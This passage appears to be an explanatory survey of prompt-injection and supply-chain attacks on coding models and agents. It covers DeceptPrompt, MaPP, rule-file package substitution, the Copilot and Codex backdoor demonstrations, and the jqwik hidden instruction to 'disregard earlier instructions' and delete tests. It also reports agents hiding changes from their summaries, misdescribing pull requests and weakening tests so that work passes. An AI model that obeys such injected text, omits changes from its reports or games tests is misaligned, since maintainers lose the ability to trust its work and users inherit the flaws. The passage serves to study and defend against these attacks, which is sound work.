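The tests covered four models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and 40 tasks in C and Python. An attack counted as a success if at least one of five answers contained the flaw and still functioned correctly.

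| Model | Flawed without the added text | Flawed with it | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| StarChat-15B | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| WizardCoder-15B | 10% | 42.5% | 5% |
| WizardCoder-3B | 22.5% | 50% | 5% |

The average increase is 38 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives 50. CodeLlama's score of zero without the attack also reflects the choice of tasks, since Wu and colleagues kept only those for which it had written secure code. A developer who asks only once faces a lower risk than the table suggests. If 62.5% of tasks produced at least one flawed answer in five, as few as 12.5% of all answers could contain the flaw.

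Only six of the 40 target flaws involved deleting a check. In one, the original C function rejected array positions that were negative or too large, and the altered version accepted negative ones. Another 32 flaws changed secure code into insecure code, for instance by replacing a function that limits the length of its input with one that does not. Four tasks involved database queries like the clinic's. The attack succeeded on three of them with CodeLlama and on none with the other models.

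The attack failed when the flaw conflicted with the request. When the task was to print some data and then free the memory that held it, the added text could not make the model free the memory first. But asking for security did not always help. CodeLlama wrote an unsafe function for reading a data file even though the request said to read it safely.

The figures for correct function need some caution. Wu and colleagues describe no unit tests, which are small programs that check a function's results. They present their published example of the missing array check as code that still works, but it would not compile as C because it tries to get the array's length in a way the language does not allow and uses an undefined variable.

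DeceptPrompt is also a borderline case of prompt injection, because the added text contains no instruction for the model to follow. The attacker has to know the task in advance to prepare the text, which would be difficult against a stranger. The experiment is better evidence that small models' tendency to write secure code was fragile than that outsiders could easily exploit that weakness.

### MaPP

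Heibel and Lowd tested a simpler attack, the Malicious Programming Prompt, or MaPP. The attacker adds fewer than 500 characters to the prompt, openly telling the model which flaw to include. The same text works for any task and any model, so the attacker doesn't need to see the developer's request or the model's probabilities.

The attacks used three flaws that would fit in almost any Python function. One sets the random-number generator to a fixed starting point, which makes supposedly random values predictable. Another prints information about the system, and a third uses more memory each time the function runs until none is left. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with unit tests. Each model attempted every problem ten times under each attack and ten times without one.

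The main results cover seven models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and an appendix adds two from Google. For each attack, the table lists the share of programs that passed the unit tests, then the share that contained the flaw.

| Model | Passed without attack | Predictable numbers | System information | Memory leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 43.8% / 91.5% | 47.3% / 84.5% | 32.1% / 97.6% |
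| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 68.9% / 99.6% | 70.4% / 93.4% | 52.8% / 63.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 79.0% / 99.9% | 83.1% / 100% | 70.7% / 99.3% |
| GPT-4 Omni | 87.9% | 88.3% / 98.6% | 88.6% / 98.4% | 80.9% / 100% |

GPT-4 Omni almost always included the flaw, and for two of the three attacks its code passed the tests as often as before. The third attack, a memory leak, required several coordinated changes and reduced every model's pass rate. Weaker models had more trouble adding the leak without breaking the function, so better programming ability made the attack more effective.

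A separate experiment used 16 tasks that were each likely to invite a particular security weakness, such as building database queries from text. Each model answered once with the attack and once without. Under attack, every model produced the chosen weakness at least 75% of the time, and GPT-4 Omni did so every time. Heibel and Lowd did not check whether this code worked, so the experiment cannot show how many of the flaws a functional test would have missed.

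No jailbreak was necessary because programmers often have good reasons to make a random-number generator predictable or print system details. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to stop it from writing such code. The code is harmful when the model puts it in the wrong place without the developer's knowledge.

The setting favoured the attacker because the attacker's text sat directly before the task in a short prompt, while a real assistant's context would contain much more. Heibel and Lowd acknowledge that the three general flaws are also easy to see in a code review.

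### Later work on bug reports

Later researchers put the attacker's text in bug reports, which strangers can often submit to a public project. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) tested agents that read a bug report and write a patch. The attack typically succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the rate reached 91% among patches that correctly fixed the reported bug. Altered reports that worked on one model often worked on others.

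Earlier attacks often led agents to write a vulnerable function that nothing else in the program called, so the flaw had no effect. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore counts a patch as a successful attack only if it passes functional validation and both introduces and uses the intended flaw. Some of MaPP's results would need to be rechecked against this stricter standard, because its second experiment left out the functional check.

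### Rule files that replace a package

A malicious dependency lets the attacker keep most of the harmful code out of the model's answer. The answer needs only one line that imports the attacker's package.

Language models sometimes invent package names by accident. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under one such name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. An attacker who relies on these accidents has to guess which names models will invent. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this guesswork by letting the attacker choose the name.

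Developers often download rule files that other people wrote. In the October 2026 study, the attacker publishes an ordinary rule file with added text that tells coding agents to use the attacker's package in place of a well-known one. The attacker then uploads that package to a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. The package offers the same functions as the original, so the finished program can still do its job while the attacker's code runs inside it.

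The researchers kept their packages in a private copy of the registry, and the packages' only "malicious" behaviour was printing a message. An automated search refined the added text by testing it on a simulated agent. The researchers measured how often an agent's code imported the package and how often the code also ran successfully and triggered the message. Both rates count only tasks for which the agent would have used the genuine package correctly without the attack.

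Across five models in the agent framework OpenHands, the code imported the package in 79.29% of tasks and ran it in 67.68%. However, the search used the same framework and model as the victim, while the study's threat model assumes that the attacker knows neither. The researchers ran a fairer test on four other combinations of framework and model, reusing text refined on a different agent. The code still imported the package in an average of 74.81% of tasks and ran it in 65.38%. In all, the study covers eight frameworks and 13 models.

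Cursor imported the attacker's package in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package and model. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 31% to 59%. Less popular packages were easier to replace than widely used ones, perhaps because models have seen fewer examples of their correct use. Within the same framework, more capable models were more vulnerable, as with MaPP.

The average import rate fell to 18.60% when the task was to reorganise an existing project. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the project's own code made the injected text a smaller part of the context. Much professional programming involves changing existing code, so the higher rates for new files may overstate the risk in that work, although the 18.60% figure comes from only 43 tasks.

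All the agents ran with confirmation steps turned off, so the figures are estimates for unattended use. A closer study of Claude Code on 87 tasks that needed the numerical package NumPy shows the effect of running code. In 27 cases it used the attacker's package to the end, including three in which it recognised the injection and complied anyway. In 33 others it wrote the malicious import, found that the package was not installed and went back to NumPy. It refused the instruction in 16 cases and silently ignored it in 11.

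Those 33 recoveries depended on the agent running its own code. A model that only writes code would have delivered its first draft, and the developer would have received the attacker's import in 69% of cases (60 of 87) instead of 31%. The developer would then see the same error about a missing package and might install it.

### How a planted flaw differs from a leak

In EchoLeak, the theft took place when the employee's browser displayed the answer. The clinic's unsafe query, by contrast, can return correct phone numbers for years before someone types a value that changes the command.

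During that time the flaw spreads with the software. If the developer's company sells the program to 200 clinics, each one receives the same flawed line. The clinics and the patients whose records are at risk may suffer more than the developer who accepted the model's answer, even though the patients never used the model and the clinics may not know that it wrote any of the code.

Repair is slower for the same reason. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers, but the clinics' supplier has to correct the function, publish a new version and get every customer to install it. Each clinic then has to check its records for signs that someone exploited the flaw before the update.

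The delay also helps defenders. A flaw that a reviewer finds before release harms no one, whereas private data can't be taken back once it reaches an attacker. The attacker also has to find out where the flaw ended up. Someone who puts instructions on a public web page may never learn which developers' assistants read it or what programs they wrote. A malicious package avoids this problem because it runs on the victim's machine and can contact its author.

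### Poisoned training data and ordinary mistakes

When a model writes code that builds a query from text, prompt injection may not be the cause. Heibel and Lowd distinguish their attack from training-data poisoning, in which the attacker puts insecure examples into the data a model learns from. The altered model then tends to write insecure code, in some versions of the attack only when the request contains a particular phrase.

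An injection affects only people whose assistants read the attacker's text, and removing that text stops it from influencing new answers. Poisoning changes the model itself, so it can affect everyone who uses the model, even with a clean context. Deleting a suspicious rule file will not fix this, and the developer has to retrain or replace the model. In both cases, code already written stays flawed until someone corrects it.

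Models also write insecure code without any attacker. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found vulnerable code in 33% to 45% of tasks, and up to 70% in Java. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its outward checks but did not achieve the task's security aim. In 52 of them, the repair introduced a new flaw.

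Telling a model to write secure code does little about this. *Broken by Default* (2026) found an average improvement of 4 percentage points. The paper suggests that models learned the mistakes from public code, where C programs, for example, often don't check the size of a block of memory.

It is therefore hard to tell what caused a single flaw. An investigator can repeat the request several times with and without the suspect text and compare the results, as Wu and colleagues did. If the flaw appears only with the text, injection is the likely explanation. If it appears both ways, the model may be poisoned or may have learned the flaw without anyone planting it, and the code alone may not be enough to tell which. Checking the finished code is useful even when the cause is unknown, because the developer needs to fix the flaw either way.

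### Static analysis and its limits

Static analysis examines a program without running it. A tool such as GitHub's CodeQL can follow a value from where a user types it to where the program uses it. The clinic's unsafe function puts the surname directly into the text of a database command, which is a well-known dangerous pattern. Heibel and Lowd used CodeQL alongside manual checks to count the weaknesses in their second experiment, so such tools can find some of the flaws that an injection produces.

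The January 2026 audit by Tessa and colleagues shows how misleading a clean result can be. They tested three methods meant to make models write secure code:

- SVEN adds trained vectors to the prompt of CodeGen, an older code model.
- SafeCoder gives CodeLlama-7B further training on security examples.
- PromSec repeatedly revises the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo until a static analyser finds no more problems.

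The auditors changed the comments around each task. One change reversed the security advice, so a comment that had recommended a check now recommended omitting it. Another rephrased comments as a beginner's questions, which a developer might do innocently. When they reversed the advice, the share of code that CodeQL rated secure fell from 93.7% to about 81% for SVEN and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder. PromSec's score, which came from a different analyser, Bandit, rose from 88% to 95%.

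A common set of Python tasks, with unit tests for both function and security, gave a very different picture.

| Method | Rated secure by CodeQL | Passed the unit tests | Did not work | Passed with reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 3.1% |

CodeQL's figures are 7.4 to 21.6 times as high as those from the unit tests. Much of the difference comes from code that did not work. In one example, PromSec's code treated a web request as the wrong kind of object and stopped with an error, yet CodeQL, Bandit and the language model GPT-4o all rated it secure. A program that cannot run is hard to exploit, so the ratio exaggerates how many usable flaws CodeQL misses. But a further 26.7% of PromSec's programs ran and failed the tests, while CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of the total.

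The audit's main result, that only 3.4% to 17.6% of code was secure and working under attack, is less reliable. The measure requires every analyser and the unit tests to agree, so its rates should never be higher than those for the unit tests alone, but some are. The same measure gave 7.0% to 15.5% without an attack, so it does not show the collapse that Tessa and colleagues describe. The unit-test rates fell under attack for all three methods, though only slightly for SafeCoder. All the underlying models are old, so the audit cannot establish how current ones would perform.

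Static analysis also depends on having rules that describe what to look for. A tool can recognise a text-built query in almost any program, but it can't check that a receptionist sees phone numbers and not diagnoses unless someone has written that rule down. If an injection makes the model leave out the permission check, the remaining code may contain no dangerous pattern. A reviewer who knows the clinic's rules is more likely to notice the missing check.

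Another model can help with the review. In *Broken by Default*, models that reviewed generated code detected 70 of 89 flaws, even though asking them for secure code had barely improved what they wrote. The reviewing model should not receive the rule file or web page that may have caused the flaw, because the attacker's text could influence the review as well.

### Checking rule files and dependencies

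Static analysis of the developer's own code is a poor defence against a malicious package, because the import looks like any other and the harmful code is inside the package. Developers can try to stop the attack earlier by scanning the rule file. Wang and colleagues tested five injection detectors on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 with their attack added. One detector missed every attack, PromptArmor missed 20% but wrongly flagged 34% of the ordinary files, and PIShield missed 21% and wrongly flagged 11%.

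Rule files are hard to scan because they consist of instructions to a model, which is what these detectors look for. The false alarms would matter even more in practice, where most files are presumably harmless. If one rule file in 100 were malicious, PIShield would flag about 12 files in every 100, and on average fewer than one of those 12 would contain an attack. Developers who saw that many false alarms would probably start ignoring the warnings.

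A dependency scanner compares a project's packages with lists of known vulnerable or malicious ones, so it can miss a package that the attacker uploaded yesterday. A lock file records each package's exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that nobody can swap the package later without being noticed. But if the model chose the attacker's package in the first place, the lock file will record that package and its correct hash.

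A list of approved packages works better against this attack. A company can run its own registry and configure its computers to install packages only from there. The malicious import would then fail, much as it did in 33 of Claude Code's 87 tasks, except that neither the agent nor the developer could fix the error by downloading the package. However, somebody has to review each new package, which slows development. An approved package can still become dangerous if an attacker takes over a later version.

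## Backdoors proposed by coding agents in Copilot and Codex

A coding agent with access to a shared project can edit the files itself, so nobody has to copy code out of an answer. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, the agent usually submits its edits as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can read and then reject or merge into the project. A pull request has a written description and a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes.

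A malicious edit cannot reach the project's users until someone merges it, so the maintainers have a chance to stop the attack. In two demonstrations, security researchers got an agent to propose a harmful change that looked like ordinary work.

### A backdoor requested through a GitHub issue

Any user can post an issue (a bug report or request) on an open-source project's GitHub page. A maintainer can assign the issue to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which writes the code and opens a pull request. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on this process in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*.

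The researchers built a small web application and posted an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained instructions that were hidden from a maintainer viewing the page but entered the agent's context, which makes this an indirect injection. The attacker needed only a GitHub account and somewhere online to host the malicious files, but the attack also depended on the maintainer assigning the issue to Copilot and merging the result.

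Copilot added the translations. It also ran an attacker-supplied script that changed the project's lock file so that the application would install a backdoored copy of a legitimate package.

The maintainer saw an ordinary request, followed by a pull request that appeared to fulfil it. The altered entry was visible in the diff, but Trail of Bits points out that programmers rarely review changes to lock files.

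Once the maintainer had merged and deployed the change, the attacker could run commands on the server. This would harm whoever operates the application and anyone whose data is on that server. If other people installed the same project, their servers would get the backdoor too. Restoring the lock file would not be enough, because the attacker might already have copied data or installed something else.

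The researchers demonstrated one working attack on a project they had created for the purpose. They reported no success rate and did not test whether real maintainers would have merged the change.

### A rule file written by a dependency

The second demonstration involved Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

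The team wrote a short Go program that printed "Hello, World!" using a malicious library, which the team also wrote. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex began the task in a new, isolated environment without internet access. During the build step, the library's code ran and created an AGENTS.md file in the project.

Codex treats such a rule file as trusted instructions. This one contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the start of every Go program and not to mention it. Codex complied, and its pull request summary omitted the delay. Codex had also added a code comment aimed at the model that writes the summary, so the first injection produced a second one.

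The finished program that NVIDIA published lacks the requested change. The summary did not reveal the delay, but a reviewer who ran the program would have waited five minutes and then seen the old greeting.

If the change had been merged, everyone who started the program would have had the same wait, which is an availability failure. A real attacker could have asked for a backdoor instead. But this attack required much more beforehand than the one that used a GitHub issue, because malicious code already had to be running inside the victim's project.

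### What the attack on Codex added

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer could see the change in the diff. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs (services that let a program query a language model) already made possible, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this "a fair assessment" but replied that agents still add a new dimension to the risk from dependencies.

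OpenAI was right about the delay itself. The program called the malicious library every time it ran, so the library could have waited five minutes before returning the greeting. A delay there would also have been harder to notice, because a library's internal code does not appear in the diff of a project that uses it.

The agent is more useful to the attacker when the malicious library itself runs in fewer places. Suppose a company uses the library only to test its software. Customers never receive the library, but they do receive any change the agent makes to the main program, and that change remains after the company discovers and removes the library.

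An attacker can also write one general instruction and let the agent adapt it to each project, which is difficult to do with fixed malicious code. OpenAI's reference to inference APIs partly answers this point, since malicious code could call a model over the internet to do the adapting. In NVIDIA's test, however, the agent's environment was offline, so the library would probably have needed Codex for this.

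Using Codex also made the change more credible. The library could have edited the program's source code directly, but the developer would then have found a change nobody had asked for. Codex presented the change as the work the developer had requested.

OpenAI's argument also applies only when the attacker starts with a compromised dependency. The attacker in the Copilot demonstration had no code running in the project, so the agent gave the attacker access they didn't already have.

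A website can also save a rule file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md, aimed at Codex, on a customer's computer. Nobody knew how it had got there.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers found an AGENTS.md file could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of an automated Codex workflow to the next. OpenAI has since separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as an untrusted input.

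### Why the agent's description is not evidence

An agent writes its description of a code change from the same context it used to write the code. If an attacker's text in that context can make the agent add a backdoor, it can also make the agent leave the backdoor out of the description, so the description is least reliable when there is a backdoor to report. Asking the agent whether it did anything else doesn't help, because the answer comes from the same context.

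An agent's description of its pull request can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and classed 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code. Of 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes it had made.

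The 1.7% is a rough estimate. In a check against human judgements, the scoring method found only 55% of the inconsistent descriptions, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. Still, most descriptions seem accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code at least as closely as human programmers' descriptions did. But a similarity score is little help in detecting one malicious line in a long change, and a reviewer who has read many accurate descriptions may stop checking them.

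A description of a code change can also be accurate but misleading. For *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote a bug report in which they complained that a security fix in the web framework Django was breaking legitimate pages, and the agent removed the fix. Copilot, acting as an automated reviewer, correctly reported the removal but called part of the deleted check "now-unused".

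### Human review

A reviewer therefore has to read the diff and decide whether the task required each change. This would have been easy in the Codex case, because the program was only a few lines long and a new greeting does not need a delay. The Copilot case was harder because the project needed a new package for the translations, so some change to the lock file was expected. The reviewer would have had to check where each package came from. A conventional program could do this check using a list of approved registries.

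GitHub now describes several controls on Copilot's agent that support human review. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who requested the work cannot approve them. By default, the project's automated jobs do not run on the agent's code until someone with permission to change the project has reviewed it and allowed them to start. The agent's commits (saved sets of changes) carry a digital signature, and a log records what it did. The signature proves that Copilot made a change, but it would also appear on changes made under an attacker's influence.

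GitHub also removes some hidden text, such as HTML comments, from issues before the agent reads them. In 2025, Trail of Bits found that its researchers' invisible instructions still reached the agent, even though GitHub was already removing HTML comments. A filter for hidden text would also not have stopped the Django report, whose request was in visible text.

Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* advises developers to review the agent's work as carefully as a colleague's. But an agent can produce changes faster than people can read them, and NVIDIA doubts that human review alone can keep up. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that when agents ask permission for each action, users get into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

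Attackers can add to this workload cheaply. In experiments by Przymus and colleagues, a malicious bug report cost about $0.0003 to generate, while running the agent on one issue cost an average of $0.87. Two experienced reviewers found the reports plausible at first glance, though a closer look would have exposed most of them. Tests were no substitute for close review, since 35 of the 51 resulting patches caused no new test failures.

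### AI review

An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired. Of the 51 bug reports, 38 were meant to make a project insecure and the rest only to waste effort. Copilot's review at least hinted at a security problem in 28 of the 38 resulting patches, while the static analyser CodeQL flagged none. But only one of the hints was a high-confidence comment, and a person still had to decide which ones mattered.

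The September 2026 study *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* tested AI review on a larger scale. The researchers added malicious requirements to 150 real programming tasks, producing 750 altered bug reports. On average, 51.7% of the reports led to a patch that fixed the original bug but also contained a working flaw. They then tested several ways of detecting the attack.

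| What the detector examined | Average accuracy | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| The patch, using static analysis | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| The bug report, using a language model | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| The patch and static-analysis results, using a language model | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| All of these together, using a language model | 65.9% | 75.8% |

The published rates imply that nearly 80% of the patches in the test were malicious, so rejecting every patch would have been slightly more accurate than using the best model. The combined review missed attacks most often because the model mistook the malicious part for an ordinary repair or feature.

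Showing the reviewing model the bug report improved its accuracy, because the model could compare the request with the patch. But the attacker wrote that report and could use it to influence the reviewer too. Withholding the report does not remove the danger, because the code under review can also contain instructions, as the comment in the Codex demonstration did. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* raises the same concern about agents that search other people's code for vulnerabilities.

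In its study of Codex, NVIDIA recommended using security agents to check pull requests before people see them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from the same red team, is more cautious. It reports that attackers routinely get around AI judges, and recommends controls enforced outside the model by conventional software. Developers should not merge a change just because an AI reviewer approved it, though a warning from one is still a good reason to look more closely.

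### Pinned dependencies

NVIDIA recommends scanning packages before use and pinning dependencies, which means specifying the exact version of each one that a project installs. Pinning protects a project when an attacker takes over a trusted library and publishes a malicious new version, because the project keeps installing the old one.

Pinning dependency versions would not have stopped NVIDIA's attack if the developer had pinned the malicious library, because it was harmful from the start. Someone also has to review changes to the pins, since the agent in the Copilot case altered the lock file that holds them.

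The main drawback of pinning dependencies is maintenance. The project does not receive security fixes automatically, so a developer has to notice each new version, check it and update the pin. If nobody does this, the project may keep using a version with publicly known flaws.

### Protected rule files

Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) recommends that projects require designated people to approve every change to a rule file. This stops an outsider from adding new instructions unnoticed through a pull request. It would not have stopped the attack on Codex, because the library created the file during the task, before there was a pull request to review.

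Making the file read-only for the agent leaves a similar gap because, as Daniel Vaughan points out, a dependency can still write to it during the build, before the agent starts. The protection has to cover every program that runs in the project. NVIDIA suggests security software that enforces the integrity of these files and alerts developers to unexpected changes.

Another method is to compare the rule file with an approved copy immediately before the agent reads it. The check should also reject any rule file that has no approved copy, since an attacker may have created it. Both the approved copy and the comparison program must be stored where dependencies cannot change them.

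These protections slow ordinary work. Developers edit rule files whenever a project's conventions change, and each edit would need approval before the agent could use it. An agent could no longer update its own instructions during a task. A legitimate tool that generates rule files would trigger alerts or stop working until someone made an exception.

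## The jqwik incident and attacks on tests

Maintainers who cannot read every line of an agent's work often rely on the project's tests to catch mistakes. The agent also runs these tests and revises its code until they pass. An attacker who interferes with the tests can therefore affect both the agent's work and the maintainers' judgement of it.

### Tests, assertions and test runners

A test is a short program that runs part of another program and checks the result. The check is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Suppose a shop applies its discount to the total for each product and then rounds to the nearest cent. This Python test checks an order of ten items at 99 cents each with 10% off:

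```python
def test_discount_on_ten_items():
    assert total(price=99, quantity=10, discount=10) == 891
```

A test runner finds the project's tests, runs them and reports how many passed. If the function wrongly rounds each item's price first, 89.1 cents becomes 89 and the total becomes 890. The assertion is then false, and the runner reports a failure.

An order of two items would not have exposed the mistake, because both methods give 178 cents. Eisele (2026), in *50 Tests and the One Case I Forgot*, uses a similar rounding error to show how 50 passing tests can miss a fault. Coverage, which measures how much of the code ran during the tests, does not help here because the faulty line runs every time, but no test checks a case where its result is wrong.

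Property-based testing depends less on the programmer's choice of examples. The programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. Eisele uses jqwik, a Java library for this.

The test runner's report may go to a terminal, a log file or a coding agent's context, mixed with anything else the tests and their libraries print. A test run can therefore bring a stranger's text into the agent's context, even if the agent has opened no web page or bug report.

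### The hidden instruction in jqwik 1.10.0

On 25 May 2026 Johannes Link, jqwik's only developer, released version 1.10.0 through Maven Central, the main public registry for Java packages. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that this version contained an instruction telling coding agents to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The library printed the instruction when tests ran, then printed control characters that erased it from the terminal. A developer watching the terminal saw nothing unusual, but the instruction remained in log files and in any output that an agent captured.

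Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line in the output of his tests. He reported it on jqwik's GitHub page on 27 May, according to *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* (2026). In the opening of his report, which the news aggregator FeedBagel reproduces, he traces the line to a function whose name describes it as a message for coding agents.

Link did this deliberately, in protest. He did not want AI agents to use jqwik, and the project's website and documentation already discouraged it. In the GitHub discussion he called the line "openly communicated resistance", as quoted in OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents*. The OSnews writer sympathised with him, arguing that people who let an AI system add code they do not understand are to blame for what follows.

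Batllet accepted that a project could oppose AI agents but objected to Link's method. TechSpot quotes him as calling the line "a maximally destructive instruction with no qualifications, no opt-out". HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, also objected that Link had hidden the message from people at a terminal and that it targeted tests written by jqwik's users as well as Link's own code, the Russian magazine Хакер reported in *Разработчик внедрил в свой код вредоносный промпт для борьбы с ИИ* (2026).

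The concealment is hard to reconcile with Link's claim of openness. The original release notes discouraged using coding agents with jqwik but, according to Snyk, did not mention the hidden line. A developer could read them and ignore Link's preference without knowing that their tests were at risk. Link described the line in the release notes only after the criticism began.

Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* reports that he then released version 1.10.1 and that jqwik's website told users to stop using 1.10.0. According to *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker*, the new version instructed agents to ignore the test results instead of deleting anything, and it made the concealment optional. This removed the threat to users' files, but an agent that obeyed could still treat broken code as finished.

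### Whether any agent obeyed

It is unclear whether any agent deleted files because of the instruction. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Register, claims that several agents obeyed and removed important files, but it does not name an affected project or describe a particular deletion.

In the only specific account, Batllet reported that Claude Code recognised the suspicious instruction and ignored it. This single case does not show how other agents behaved, and Batllet thought a less resistant agent could have carried out the instruction on a user's computer.

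### What the injection gave the maintainer

As in NVIDIA's test of Codex, the library already ran on developers' computers, so Link could have deleted files with ordinary code.

The injection let Link choose his targets. Ordinary deletion code would have harmed everyone who ran the new version, including people who shared his views on AI, whereas the printed line could harm only those who gave the output to a model that followed it. A conventional scanner searching for code that deletes files would also have missed the injection, because the new code only printed a sentence.

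Pinning jqwik to an earlier version would have kept 1.10.0 out of a project. A developer whose agent had deleted tests could usually restore them from version control, though any work since the last commit might be lost.

### Four attacks on tests

The two versions of jqwik contained instructions for different attacks. An attacker can also inject instructions for an agent to weaken an existing test or write one that accepts a mistake. The table shows all four attacks applied to the shop's discount test, assuming that the project has 50 tests and that the function being tested wrongly returns 890.

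| Attack | The discount test afterwards | The runner's report | What the diff shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the test | Gone | 49 tests, all passed | Removed lines |
| Weakening its assertion | Accepts any total above zero | 50 tests, all passed | One altered line |
| Disregarding its result | Still expects 891 | 50 tests, one failed | No change to the test |
| Writing a test that accepts the flaw | Expects 890 from the start | 50 tests, all passed | A new test |

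Deleting a test is the easiest attack to notice, because the number of tests falls. But a maintainer who checks only for failures would miss it, since all the remaining tests pass.

Weakening an assertion does not change the number of tests or the coverage. The test still runs the pricing function but no longer checks the exact price. The reviewer has to notice the altered line and ask whether the task required the change.

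Agents also change tests when no attacker is involved. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, discusses an agent that rewrote a failing test and claimed the test had been wrong. Such a claim is sometimes true, for example if the shop decides to round each item separately, so that 891 is no longer the right answer and somebody has to change the assertion. A reviewer therefore needs to know the shop's rule to tell a correction from an attack.

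When an agent disregards test results, the tests stay intact. The agent may report that it has finished while a test is still failing, and it loses error messages that could have helped it fix the code. The damage goes no further if a build pipeline reruns the tests and rejects any change that fails, because the pipeline acts on the result and does not interpret the printed text as an instruction.

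A test written to match a flaw can cause trouble long after the attack. The new test makes the agent look careful, and it increases test coverage. If a programmer later corrects the function so that it returns 891, the test fails. An agent that has to make every test pass may then reintroduce the flaw.

An attacker could also plant text outside the testing library, for example by falsely claiming in a bug report that the shop rounds each item separately. An agent that relied on the report might change both the function and the test. The test would then pass even though the shop was charging customers the wrong price.

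### The cost of false assurance

A test suite that no longer works can be worse than no tests, because developers still trust it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of changes are flawed, that working tests catch 80% of the flaws, and that sound changes always pass.

Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The tests catch 80 of the flawed changes and miss 20, so 920 changes pass. About 2.2% of those are flawed.

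Now suppose an attacker neutralises the tests so that all 1,000 changes pass, including the 100 flawed ones. The true flaw rate among accepted changes is back to 10%, but a developer who does not know about the attack still believes it is 2.2%. The project accepts 80 flawed changes that working tests would have stopped. A developer who knew the tests were useless might have reviewed the code more carefully and found some of those flaws.

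In general, if *f* is the share of changes that are flawed and *c* is the share of flaws that the tests catch, then

P(flawed, given a pass) = *f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*)

The more flaws the tests normally catch, the more a developer underestimates the flaw rate when an attacker disables them. If the intact tests caught 95% of flaws, about 0.55% of passing changes would be flawed. Disabling those tests would make the true figure about 18 times what the developer believed, compared with 4.6 times in the first example. An attack that only halves the catch rate, from 80% to 40%, still leaves about 6.3% of passing changes flawed.

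The same figures could help detect a broad attack. Intact tests would reject 8% of changes, so a long run without failures should look suspicious. If changes were independent, 50 in a row would pass intact tests only about 1.5% of the time. Real changes are often related, so such a run is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

A careful attacker would avoid this pattern by planting one flaw and interfering only with the test that could expose it. The other tests would still catch ordinary mistakes, so the overall failure rate would hardly change. The 10% figure also would not apply to the attacker's change, which is certain to be flawed.

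### Malicious code in test files

Test files can also do harm simply because agents run them. *Beyond the Payload*, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues at Zhejiang University, studies this risk with a benchmark called CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"), which covers 20 real projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. In the benchmark, the attacker can change any file in a project but does not know what the user will ask or how the user's computer is set up.

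The benchmark has 1,920 instances. The researchers combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of additional instructions for the agent into 48 combinations. They tried each one on all 20 projects with two versions of the attack. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a simulated attacker's server.

The attacker's code was in a configuration file when the task was to install the project, and in a test file for the other three tasks. These are the results for Codex with the model GPT-5.4:

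| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
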